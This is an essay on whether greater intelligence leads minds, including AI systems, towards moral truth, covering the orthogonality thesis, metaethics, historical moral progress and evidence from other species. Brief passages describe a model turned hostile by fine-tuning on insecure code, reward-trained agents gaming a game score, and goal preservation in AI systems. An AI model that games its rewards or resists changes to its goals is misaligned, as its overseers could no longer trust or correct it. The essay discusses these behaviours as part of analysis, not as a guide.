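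Asking a model to finish a sentence also shows how its training texts would probably continue, but the convergence claim is about what a mind would conclude after reflection. People in 1913 could read strong arguments for women's suffrage and against racial hierarchy, and TypewriterLM's books presumably contain many of them. A model can learn to reproduce these arguments and the replies to them without weighing them against each other. This is one reason to doubt that period models count as an independent kind of mind.

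Researchers could get closer to reflection by training period models to reason. Developers already improve modern models by rewarding correct solutions to problems in mathematics and logic, and these subjects existed in 1913. Researchers could train TypewriterLM the same way, using only problems from its own era and no moral examples, and then ask again for its verdicts on slavery, women's suffrage and racial hierarchy. If its reasoning improved but its verdicts didn't change, that would suggest that reasoning skill alone doesn't move a system away from the morals of its texts. If the verdicts moved towards the views of the era's dissenters, the tendency claim would have its first support from a system that was never taught the morals of a later age.

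## Philosophical arguments on whether intelligence leads to moral truth

Language models trained on old texts are too weak to show what a much abler mind would conclude about morality, so philosophers have had to rely on argument. The case for expecting such a mind to be moral has three links:

1. Truth: some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks.
2. Discovery: a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out which ones.
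3. Motivation: a mind that found them would act on them.

If all three links hold, any sufficiently intelligent mind will act rightly, and both the sufficiency claim and the convergence claim are true. If any link fails, the argument fails, but intelligence might still affect morals. Minds could also come to agree because they had similar origins or teachers.

Dung discusses an argument of this kind by the mathematician Olle Häggström. It combines moral realism with the claims that people can know moral truths and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it (moral internalism). Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65.4 percent of metaethicists, who study the nature of moral claims, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41.2 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both (0.654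 × 0.412), and Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists. Even if every internalist were a realist, the share would be only 41.2 percent, so most specialists don't accept the whole argument, though they disagree about where it fails.

### Hume and Kant on reason and motive

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume gave the classic argument against the idea that intelligence leads to moral truth. He thought that reason could work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discover facts, including what causes what, but that neither gives anyone a goal. For example, learning that a bridge is unsafe stops a walker only if he already wants to live. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

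Hume then applied this to morality. He argued that moral convictions can't come from reason alone, because they often move people to act and reason alone never does. He traced them to feeling, especially sympathy with other people.

Which link in the chain this argument breaks depends on what counts as finding a moral truth. If it only means learning a fact, an intelligent mind might learn the fact and not care, so the link from discovery to motivation fails. If it means making a judgement that motivates the person who makes it, that link holds, but intelligence alone can't produce such a judgement, so the link from intelligence to discovery fails. Hume's view is closer to the second.

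Thomas Nagel objected in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a desire can result from seeing a reason. Learning that a tooth will hurt next month may cause a man to want a dentist's appointment. A follower of Hume will say that the man already cared about his future comfort. Both explanations fit his behaviour, so observing behaviour is unlikely to settle the dispute.

Kant held that morality binds every rational being, whatever it wants. His best-known test of a principle is whether a person could will that everyone act on it. For example, a man who needs money might consider borrowing it on a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow the money. He can't consistently will both his plan and its general adoption, so the plan is wrong. A critic can reply that the man wants to be an exception, which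 is contradictory only if he already accepts that other people count as much as he does.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attribute to Kant the view that greater rationality or intelligence brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. This reading is fairer for rationality, which for Kant included the capacity to act on principle, than for intelligence. In the opening pages of the *Groundwork*, he warns that understanding, wit and judgement can do great harm in a person whose will is bad, and that a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous. He also thought that ordinary people know their duty well enough without being clever, but often fail to do it.

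Gewirth tried to derive morality from the fact that people act for purposes. Anyone who acts needs freedom and basic well-being, because without them no purpose can succeed. Gewirth argued that agents must therefore claim a right to these things. Since their only ground for the claim is that they are agents, he argued, consistency requires them to grant the same right to every other agent. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A tyrant can say that he needs his freedom and will fight for it without saying that anyone *ought* to respect it. If he never claims a right, consistency does not require him to grant one to others, however intelligent he is.

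### Smith and Street on fully rational agents

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith tried to reconcile moral truth with much of Hume's psychology. In his view, calling an act right roughly means that everyone would want it done if they were fully rational. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that fit together. Someone who believes that he would want to keep his promise if he were fully rational, yet has no desire to keep it, is incoherent by his own standards. Moral beliefs therefore tend to motivate practically rational people.

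On Smith's account, there are moral truths only if fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things. As evidence that they would, he argues that moral argument has often led people to agree on questions that once divided them, so today's disagreements may end too. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* challenges this inference because people can come to agree through processes other than reasoning. Conquest or imitation, for example, could produce agreement. Smith would need separate evidence that people agreed because the arguments were good.

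Sharon Street, an American philosopher, denies that coherent reasoning leads everyone to the same moral conclusions. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He is not mistaken about any ordinary fact, and his desires are perfectly consistent. Street concludes, contrary to many people's intuition, that he has no reason not to torture anyone, because reasons depend on an agent's own values and nothing in his values counts against torture. She holds that everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him.

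Smith could answer that a fully rational Caligula would lose his taste for cruelty. But if being rational only means being informed and coherent, it is hard to see why he would. If it also means caring about other people's pain, fully rational agents will be kind, but someone could then be extremely intelligent without being fully rational.

Street argued against the link between intelligence and moral truth in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, such as the welfare of their children. If moral truths played no part in that influence, it would be a remarkable coincidence for human values to match them. A moral realist could say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect moral truths. But parents who look after their children leave more descendants whether or not they ought to look after them, so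 the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. Realists reply that people can correct their evolved tendencies by reflection. Street answers that people reflecting on one value judge it by their other values, which evolution also influenced.

| Philosopher | Truth | Discovery | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Morality depends on human feeling | Reason alone cannot do it | Feelings move people, but reason alone does not |
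| Kant | Moral laws come from reason itself | Ordinary reason is enough | A perfectly rational will always obeys, but people often don't |
| Smith | Depends on whether fully rational people would agree | Requires full information and coherent desires | Holds for practically rational people |
| Street | No moral truth is independent of every agent's values | Agents can work out what their own values imply | Agents have reason to act only on their own values |

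### The case for the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis extends this dispute to artificial agents. The basic argument for it is that planning can serve any goal, so an agent's beliefs about the world and its skill at planning do not determine its goals. Knowing how a disease spreads, for example, helps both a doctor who wants to stop it and a terrorist who wants to start an epidemic.

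Hume's theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if some moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, because skill at planning might not include whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

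The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple mind may be unable to hold very complex goals, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was.

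Armstrong's most useful argument separates prediction from choice. He imagines an oracle, a system that accurately predicts what would happen if someone took a given action. An agent of ordinary ability, with almost any goal, could ask the oracle about each possible action and choose the one that serves the goal best. Together they would pursue that goal with superhuman skill. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must therefore explain why nobody could build such an oracle, or why it would help only agents with decent goals. They could argue that a sufficiently able oracle would have moral goals of its own and refuse to help a torturer, but answering factual questions doesn't obviously require caring about who is asking.

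This argument supports the thesis only as a claim about what is possible. Armstrong also proposes a "still weaker" thesis, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that readers will naturally take this wording as the stronger claim that an intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another, which Armstrong's arguments don't show. The post suggests several ways intelligence and decent goals could usually go together. Most developers want to build systems that are safe for people, and they might mostly succeed. Or it might be very hard to understand social life well without acquiring some real sense of responsibility. These are guesses, but the oracle argument doesn't rule them out.

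### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon argue that warnings about superintelligent machines use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The people who give these warnings imagine something like human intelligence, only greater, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching given goals. A human-like intelligence can also reconsider its goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide to let the child win, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

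Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. To be dangerous, it must be able to think beyond the board and realize, for example, that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They see no reason why a program that can think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

However, the thought about bribery is a prediction about what would lead to a win, while the thought that some things matter more than Go is a ranking of outcomes by a standard other than winning. The program could know that people rank outcomes this way, and use this to predict what they will do, without ranking outcomes that way itself.

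Dung makes the related reply that a system able to revise its goal may still have no motive to do so, because it will judge the revision by its current goal. His example is a football player who wants his team to win. If the player stopped wanting this, he might join the other side and his team would be more likely to lose, so wanting his team to win gives him a reason to keep wanting it. Bostrom mentions some exceptions, including agents that change their goals so that others will trust them to keep a bargain, and agents that already want to become more compassionate.

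Müller and Cannon can point out that people revise their goals. Dung answers that a human's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. But many people care about things like their country, religion or honour for their own sake, and some later stop. Dung's other answer, that artificial minds may differ from human ones in this respect, is more convincing, but it leaves open whether reasoning can change people's final goals.

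Reasoning can probably lead people to criticize their final goals, because they have more than one. An agent with a single final goal has no other standard by which to criticize it. A slave-owning planter who values both liberty and his income can see that defending liberty conflicts with how he earns his income. A more intelligent planter might notice this sooner, but logic doesn't determine which he should give up. He could free his slaves or decide that liberty belongs only to people like himself.

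### Moral judgement without moral motivation

Häggström's argument relies on internalism to connect knowing what is right with doing it. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what to call a moral judgement. Even a strict internalist can accept that an ethics expert might feel no inclination to behave well. The internalist will say that the expert isn't sincerely judging anything to be right and is only using the word "right" as other people use it. The internalist can say the same of a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone.

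On a strong internalist view, nobody counts as having found a moral truth until it motivates them. This makes it true by definition that anyone who finds a moral truth will be motivated by it, but we can then no longer assume that intelligence is enough to find one. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

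The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a different connection, through learning. Noticing what matters morally and noticing what matters for other purposes may depend on each other, so a mind with great general ability would normally acquire moral sensitivity too. The two Iowa patients with brain damage from infancy fit this suggestion because they learned poorly from consequences both in a card game and in their dealings with people. Dung objects that moral sensitivity is an ability, and an agent can use an ability for any goal. A swindler, for example, needs a good sense of what his victims will consider fair.

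Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that agents can't acquire certain abilities without having certain goals. He sees reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it, as some evidence that they can. A system can become excellent at earning almost any reward that isn't too rare. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving endlessly in circles. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills no matter what it was rewarded for.

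### The comparison with mathematics

Moral realists often compare moral truths with mathematical ones. The British philosopher W. D. Ross wrote in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that basic moral principles are self-evident in the way mathematical axioms are. Nobody can see or touch a prime number, yet intelligent people discover truths about primes. A mind much more intelligent than ours would presumably know more mathematics, so a realist may expect it to know more about ethics too.

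This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can't know moral truths simply because our senses can't detect them. But agents have a reason to get mathematics right whatever their goals, because bad arithmetic can ruin almost any plan. An agent with a mistaken moral view can still carry out its plans. For example, Aristotle's belief in natural slavery did not make his household harder to run.

Mathematics also shows that consistent reasoners can start from different assumptions. Mathematicians assumed for about two thousand years that Euclid's geometry was the only one, until they found in the nineteenth century that replacing his postulate about parallel lines produced other geometries that were just as consistent. Reasoning shows what follows from each set of postulates but not which set to adopt. If moral systems are similar, an extremely intelligent mind could work out everything that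 follows from valuing kindness or cruelty and have no reason to prefer either. A realist will say that some moral starting points, such as the badness of pain, are as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Caligula would agree that pain is bad for the person who feels it, but deny that this gives him a reason not to cause it.

People can have great mathematical insight without moral insight. Frege and Teichmüller, for example, had rare gifts for mathematics and logic, and both were antisemites. Moral realists can reply that resentment and propaganda distort moral thinking more than mathematical thinking. That may well be true, but then discovering moral truths takes more than the intelligence needed to discover mathematical ones.

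### Aaronson on education

Aaronson compares a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips to people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science but now live mostly for heroin. He says such minds are possible, but someone normally had to work to separate their intelligence from their goals. He proposes the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of the orthogonality thesis.

One can take the joke literally, because statisticians can represent two measures as arrows whose correlation equals the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0 means a right angle, and the correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and tolerance means an angle of about 78 degrees.

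Experiments on language models give some idea of how much effort it takes to separate intelligence from good behaviour. Betley and colleagues made some of GPT-4o's answers hostile by retraining it on insecure code. This took little effort compared with the original training, but it did take some, as Aaronson would expect. GPT-4o's earlier good behaviour was also partly the result of deliberate training.

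Aaronson's main argument is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, by widening their empathy and helping to end slavery. He says that anyone who accepts orthogonality in practice must think education is good only for people who already share our values, and he can't accept that.

But most people already care somewhat about others. Education can improve their particular aims by showing them who is suffering and why, but it won't necessarily do the same for a mind that doesn't care. A torturer who studies anatomy may only become better at torture. Education could therefore make people better on the whole even if intelligence and goals were unrelated among minds in general.

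Schools can change people's goals, but the historical evidence on whether they improve them is also mixed. Weil found that education's effect on antisemitism depended on the country and the decade, and German universities trained many of the officials who organized the Holocaust.

### Huemer's argument from history

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses moral progress as evidence for moral truth. Over the centuries, people in much of the world have turned against slavery, judicial torture, wars of conquest and the exclusion of women from politics. Huemer describes this as a trend towards liberal values, meaning respect for people as equals and reluctance to use force against them. He argues that biological evolution is too slow to explain the trend, and that random cultural change would not keep moving in one direction on so many separate issues. He concludes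 that humanity is becoming more liberal because liberalism is objectively correct. In his view, some people see past the biases of their society and gradually persuade others.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the trend would be without moral truth. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially gives realism a 50 percent probability. If the trend was 80 percent likely under realism and 40 percent likely otherwise, the probability of realism rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 percent. If rival explanations make the trend just as likely without realism, the probability stays at 50 percent. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that antirealism explains the historical record better than realism does.

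In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that rising wealth changes values in predictable ways, and that this rival explanation fits the evidence much better than the slow learning of moral truth. Wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals, so his explanation could hold even if rich people are no more liberal than their poorer neighbours. Hanson points out that rich societies have far fewer children, even when rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. He also doubts that moral opinions vary less today than they did thousands of years ago. If he is right, they have changed without converging.

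Wealth as an explanation for the liberal trend fits the timing fairly well, since much of the trend came after industrialization, but it fits some cases badly. Saudi Arabia is richer than many countries that give women and dissidents more freedom. The historian Seymour Drescher has argued that Britain's slave trade was still profitable when Britain abolished it in 1807, so economic interest doesn't easily explain that decision.

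The Atlantic slave trade reached its height in the late eighteenth century, when European commerce and science were both expanding. This complicates the suggestion that trade might also make people more tolerant by giving them a reason to treat strangers as customers. It is awkward for Huemer's view too, because some of the most learned societies in the world had spent three centuries moving away from the truth about slavery.

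Shared institutions explain why so many countries now profess similar values. Britain used its navy to suppress other nations' slave trading, and the Allies oversaw new constitutions in West Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Countries that adopt the institutions of powerful states haven't discovered liberalism independently. Francis Galton raised the same problem of independence in the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared customs across hundreds of societies as if each had developed them separately. If a hundred countries took their values from a few sources, their agreement may count as only a few independent observations.

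Copying can't explain why the countries that others copied became liberal. *Moral Teleology* attributes moral progress to cultural evolution, in which institutions store improvements and pass them on, and rejects a realist explanation. The argument model of Eriksson and colleagues explains the direction of change by the wide appeal of arguments about harm and fairness. A realist can say that people share these concerns because harm and unfairness really are wrong. Street would say that people who cared about such things left more descendants.

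None of these rival explanations accounts for everything, but they can all be partly true. Together they make a liberal trend fairly likely even if there are no moral truths, so the trend is only weak evidence for moral realism.

Even if Huemer is right that societies found moral truth by correcting their biases over many generations, rising intelligence did not produce the discovery. Alcidamas declared in the fourth century BC that nature had made no one a slave, and human brains have hardly changed since. A single very intelligent mind might correct its biases and find moral truth faster, but the history of liberalism gives little reason to expect it.

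### What the brilliant defenders of slavery add

Aristotle and Kant are evidence mainly about whether intelligence leads people to discover moral truths. If slavery is wrong, two of the most intelligent people who ever lived failed to see it, even though Aristotle had recorded the objection himself and Kant had stated a principle that ruled slavery out. So even the greatest human intelligence is not enough by itself to find moral truths, though it might be when combined with something else, such as having no personal stake in the answer. Someone could still claim that a mind far more intelligent than Kant's would have succeeded, but no such mind has lived, so the claim can't be tested against history.

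The moral mistakes of very intelligent people are weak evidence about whether moral truths exist. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral codes differ because people live differently, not because some people see objective values more clearly than others. But very intelligent people also make mistakes about questions that certainly have answers. Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, calculated in 1897 that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, far below its actual age of about 4.5 billion years.

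Aristotle and Kant also tell us little about motivation, since neither of them knew that slavery was wrong and disregarded that knowledge. People who condemned slavery but still kept slaves are better evidence. Patrick Henry, a leader of the American Revolution, admitted in a letter of 1773 that he could not justify owning slaves, but cited the inconvenience of living without them. He seems to have been ashamed, so his moral judgement had some effect on him, but not enough to make him free anyone. More intelligence would not obviously have helped, because he had already reached the right conclusion.

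## What one species can show about all possible intelligences

The evidence from history, surveys and clinics all comes from human beings, and language models learned from human writing. The convergence claim covers every sufficiently intelligent and informed mind, including any that evolved on another planet or that people may one day build. Even excellent evidence about humans might reveal little about those other minds.

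### Eight billion people and one kind of mind

People resemble one another in ways that are easy to overlook. The short introduction *Mind design space* points out that it is safe to assume a stranger feels happiness, sadness and anger, has the usual senses and speaks a language. People also have nearly the same brain design and depend on adults through a long childhood. Any of these features could affect how intelligence relates to morals. For example, if intelligence makes people kinder by helping them imagine other people's pain, it will do so only in minds that find someone else's pain unpleasant.

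A pollster who questions ten members of one family learns less about the country than one who questions ten strangers. Statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones. Suppose that n observations each have variance σ², and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ because of their common origin. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas the average of m independent observations has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

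m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The table applies this to eight billion people.

| Similarity due to common origin (ρ) | Independent cases that eight billion people amount to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |
| 0.1 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | about 100 |
| 0 | 8 billion |

Once n is large, the result is very close to 1/ρ, so studying more people hardly helps. Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare related species. According to *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015), a set of related species usually counts as fewer observations than it has members, and in extreme cases as only one. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (2008) shows that when researchers estimate a common ancestor's traits, adding more descendants can't raise the effective sample size beyond a certain limit.

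Under the formula, effective sample size depends on the question. Existing surveys include plenty of people for estimating how intelligence and prejudice are related among North Americans and Europeans. The effective sample size shrinks only when someone uses these surveys to learn about minds in general.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ, the share of all variation among minds that comes from differences between kinds of mind rather than between members of one kind. Measuring it would take several kinds of mind with separate origins, which we lack. ρ may also differ from one trait to another. The same human brain design supported disapproval of interracial marriage in 1958 and approval in 2021, so it evidently leaves some attitudes open. It may leave much less room for variation in whether a mind can feel sympathy at all.

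### Estimating from a single case

We can also see how little one case reveals by asking how much it should change someone's opinion. Take a trait that a kind of mind might have, such as a tendency for its more intelligent members to care about more of their fellow creatures. Let s be the share of all kinds of mind that have the trait. Someone who has no idea what s is might start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The expected share is then 1/2.

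Now suppose that human beings turn out to have the trait. If s is 0.8, a randomly chosen kind of mind has an 80 percent chance of having it, and if s is 0.2, a 20 percent chance. The observation therefore makes a share of 0.8 four times as credible as a share of 0.2. In general, each value of s gains weight in proportion to s, which gives a probability density of 2s. The expected share becomes

∫₀¹ s × 2s ds = 2/3.

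The probability that the true share lies below a value s is s², so there is still a 5 percent chance that fewer than about 22 percent of kinds of mind have the trait. Observing one case raises the estimate from a half to two thirds but rules out very little.

Even this modest result depends on the uniform prior. Other people might reasonably start with other priors, and the same observation would affect their views differently.

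| Opinion beforehand | Expected share before | Expected share after |
|---|---|---|
| Every share is equally likely | 50% | 67% |
| The share is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances | 50% | 82% |
| The share is close to half, held as firmly as if ten kinds with the trait and ten without were already known | 50% | 52% |

The calculation also assumes that humans are a random draw from all kinds of mind. That is doubtful, because only certain kinds of mind will ever ask the question. If a species needs the trait to build universities, every species with universities will have it, however rare it is elsewhere. The human example would then leave the estimate at about a half.

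It is also unclear what to count as a kind of mind. Someone who counts every program that could run a mind will get a different share from someone who counts only species that evolve, even if both treat each kind they count as equally likely.

The human example is equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. If careful studies showed that intelligence has no effect on people's values, the expected share of kinds with the trait would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, with a 5 percent chance that the true share is above 78 percent. Anyone who cites Aristotle and Kant to show that intelligence never shapes values is therefore relying on the same single species as someone who cites the abolition of slavery to show that it always improves them.

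A single case can still prove that two traits can coexist. Kant, for example, was a philosophical genius who believed in a racial hierarchy. No later discovery about other minds could change what his case proves.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers study the structure of "the space of possible minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, takes the phrase to cover the animals that have lived on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every form of artificial intelligence people might build. RealClearBooks' *Conscious exotica* (2020) adds that imagined creatures from other planets belong in the space even if we are alone in the universe, because it includes minds that are merely possible. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there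 are infinitely many of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, warns against generalizing about possible minds. He pictures humanity as a tiny dot in a vast region of them. Among minds that can be described in a trillion bits or less, he argues, a claim that *all* of them do something has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that *some* mind does it has as many chances to be true. He thinks people make mistakes about other minds by imagining what they would do in the other mind's place.

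Universal claims are less hopeless than his numbers suggest. The claim that every multiple of four is even has infinitely many chances to be false, but being a multiple of four guarantees being even. Gewirth and Kant thought they had found similar guarantees in the nature of agency and reason. The size of the space wouldn't matter if one of their arguments worked, but it does matter to anyone who has no such argument and is generalizing from examples.

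Yudkowsky also says that two artificial minds might be less alike than a human and a petunia, which at least use the same molecular machine to supply their cells with energy. One critic answered that two things can share parts without being very similar overall. Almost every English document contains the word "the", but an English novel is more like a Russian novel than an English menu. Likewise, if similar problems led minds with entirely different origins to similar solutions, those minds could resemble each other in the respects that matter for morality.

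Some possible minds are also more likely to exist than others, so we can't work out what proportion of real minds would have good or bad values by counting the points with those values on Yudkowsky's map.

### Extrapolating beyond human intelligence

A mind can be unfamiliar because of its origin or because it is far more intelligent than any person. About 95 percent of people score between 70 and 130 on intelligence tests, so studies of intelligence and attitudes provide the most evidence about that range.

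If intelligence and tolerance correlate at 0.2, a straight line can describe the relation: T = 0.2z, where z is a person's intelligence and T is the expected tolerance, both in standard deviations from the average. But the curve T = 0.2z − 0.002z³ would fit the same people about as well. At an IQ of 130 (z = 2), the line gives 0.40 and the curve gives 0.38, a difference few surveys could detect. For a mind 20 standard deviations above average in intelligence, the line predicts tolerance 4 standard deviations above average, and the curve predicts 12 below. The meaning of 20 standard deviations is also unclear, since intelligence tests rank people against other people.

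A participant in an online discussion of intelligence and goals drew an analogy with rockets. The Saturn V, the huge rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, had a far better record than many smaller rockets because engineers tested it with great care, knowing how expensive a failure would be. Size alone did not make it reliable, since the Soviet N1 was about as large and failed on all four of its launches. The Saturn V's record therefore gives no reason to expect that an untested rocket a hundred times its size would be safer still.

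One participant in that discussion objected that nothing comparable explains why more intelligent people would be safer, since nobody tests them more thoroughly. But societies educate their most intelligent members for longer. In the Minnesota college study, intelligence was associated with less traditional views mainly among people who had been to college. If education helps make intelligent people more tolerant, a mind that no society has educated might lack that tendency, however intelligent it is.

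Extrapolation works well when people understand the cause. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know what keeps the Moon and Earth in their orbits. If intelligent people become more tolerant because they notice inconsistencies in their own principles, something similar might happen in any mind that starts with comparable principles. But if it's because they quickly learn which opinions their society respects, the effect would depend on the society. Researchers studying humans haven't settled which explanation is right, so the correlation between intelligence and tolerance is a poor guide to minds outside the human range.

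### How people judge an intelligent machine

Myers and Everett found in nine studies that people infer morals from intelligence anyway. They asked separately about the moral competence and moral motivation people expect from a more intelligent agent. Moral competence includes knowing moral norms and predicting when an action will do harm. Moral motivation is how much the agent cares about helping others, avoiding harm and being fair. In several of the studies, they told participants to think of intelligence only as skill at achieving whatever goals the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

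Participants expected a more intelligent agent to be more competent, which is reasonable because knowing what people consider wrong is partly a matter of learning. But they also expected the agent to care more. In one study they rated either an AI or a man called Tom, read that a breakthrough had made that agent vastly more intelligent, and then rated it again. Ratings of moral motivation rose for both, and about twice as much for the AI (a standardized effect of 1.07, compared with 0.56 for Tom). When Myers and Everett asked other participants directly how much the breakthrough would change the agent, those participants expected about the same changes in the AI as in Tom.

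People may be generalizing from humans, the only highly intelligent agents they have known, but that doesn't explain why the inference was sometimes stronger for the AI. Myers and Everett suggest that people think morality comes naturally to humans, whereas a machine would have to work it out by reasoning and so would need more intelligence to become moral. A general halo effect doesn't fit the results very well either, because raising an agent's morality changed its rated intelligence more than raising its intelligence changed its rated morality.

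In the last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make both the AI and the man more trustworthy but also more dangerous. Across all nine studies, the results on danger were mixed. The participants were British and judged short written descriptions, so people elsewhere, or people who had used a real system for months, might answer differently.

These ratings are evidence about human expectations, not about machines, because everyone who shares the expectation formed it in a world where the only highly intelligent agents were human. It can still feel like knowledge because so many people share it.

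### Darwin's bees

In the 1870s, Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. Such an animal would remember its past actions. A desire such as hunger fades once satisfied, but the social instinct is always present. An animal that had neglected its companions to satisfy a passing desire would therefore look back with dissatisfaction, and this is the beginning of remorse. Language would then let the community express its wishes, and habit would strengthen obedience to them.

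Darwin thought that such animals could differ in what their consciences told them was right. If people lived under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill the drones. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The bees would still have a sense of right and wrong, but they would approve of different things than we do.

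If Darwin is right, intelligence turns the instincts of social animals into a conscience. The content of that conscience depends on the instincts they evolved, so the claim that all intelligent species converge on the same view of what is right would be false even if they all had moral feelings.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls, so greater intelligence might not lead to anything milder. Darwin's point is fair for the average bee but not for a superior one, since Sidgwick could say that those societies hadn't yet thought enough about the practice, and many have since given it up. But Sidgwick needs to explain what would motivate the bee. A bee that feels nothing when a brother dies has no obvious reason to prefer a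 method that spares him, even if it is clever enough to think of one.

The writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that Darwin's theory reversed social duty. Darwin replied that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of the community. A defender of the convergence claim could find some support in this reply, since intelligent bees and humans might agree that everyone should serve the common good, but they would still disagree about whether to kill their brothers.

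### Whether social life leads to cooperation

Darwin thought that communities with more sympathetic members would flourish and raise more offspring. Living together may therefore push all social species towards cooperation, and perhaps only social species ever become highly intelligent. If both are true, every highly intelligent species would be pushed towards cooperation, even though most kinds of mind may be possible.

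A simple calculation shows why cooperation might spread even among unsympathetic minds. Two agents can do each other a favour whenever they meet, at a cost of 1 to the giver and a benefit of 3 to the receiver. After each meeting, the chance that they will meet again is w. If both keep doing favours, each gains 2 per meeting, or 2/(1 − w) in total on average. An agent that accepts a favour and gives nothing gains 3 once, after which its partner stops helping. Cooperation pays better if

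2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3.

This calculation does not require the agents to be human or to care about each other. More intelligent agents might also be better at seeing that the future favours are worth more than the immediate gain.

But the calculation requires a partner who can refuse to help. A planter could force enslaved people to work, so he gained their labour without doing them favours in return. He could still be honest and helpful to other planters, on whom he depended. People can therefore cooperate within a group and be very cruel to those outside it. Darwin noticed the same limit in animals, whose sympathy extends to their own community but not to their whole species.

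Later in the same chapter, Darwin proposed that as tribes merged into nations, reason would lead people to extend their sympathy to the whole nation and eventually to all nations and races. That may describe part of human history, but that history also includes long reversals, such as the centuries in which the Atlantic slave trade grew. An artificial mind that had never depended on others might lack the social instincts for reason to extend. If it were also so powerful that it lost nothing when others refused to help it, the argument from repeated favours would give it no reason to cooperate.

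### Crows, octopuses and language models

We would learn more from a second independent kind of mind than from another eight billion people. Starting from the uniform prior, if it had the same trait as humans, the expected share of kinds with the trait would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. With humans alone, there is a 5 percent chance that the true share is below about 22 percent, and the second kind would raise that threshold to about 37 percent.

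Other animals are the obvious source of evidence beyond humans. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes researchers' surprise at finding complex thinking first in other primates, then in crows and parrots, and most recently in octopuses and honey bees. Distant relatives of humans are the most useful. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* found that, in the evolutionary trees it examined, 15 well-chosen species gave almost as much information about the common ancestor as all the species did. By the same reasoning, an octopus adds more to what we know from humans than another ape would.

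Humans and crows last shared an ancestor roughly 300 million years ago, and humans and octopuses more than 500 million years ago. The ancestor we share with octopuses was probably a small creature with a very simple nervous system, so octopuses developed most of their intelligence separately from ours. Crows form long partnerships and feed their young for weeks after they leave the nest. Most octopuses live alone, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. Octopuses are therefore evidence that intelligence, at least up to their level, doesn't require social life. Someone could still argue that a species needs companions and language to become much more intelligent.

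There is some evidence of kindness among animals. The zoologist Edward Blyth told Darwin that he had seen Indian crows feeding two or three blind companions. But Darwin also described herds that drive out or gore a wounded member, and he was cautious about what animals feel when they watch one another suffer. These anecdotes describe conduct, and no animal has explained what it considers right. Animals can therefore show which social feelings accompany intelligence, but not whether intelligent minds come to agree about morality.

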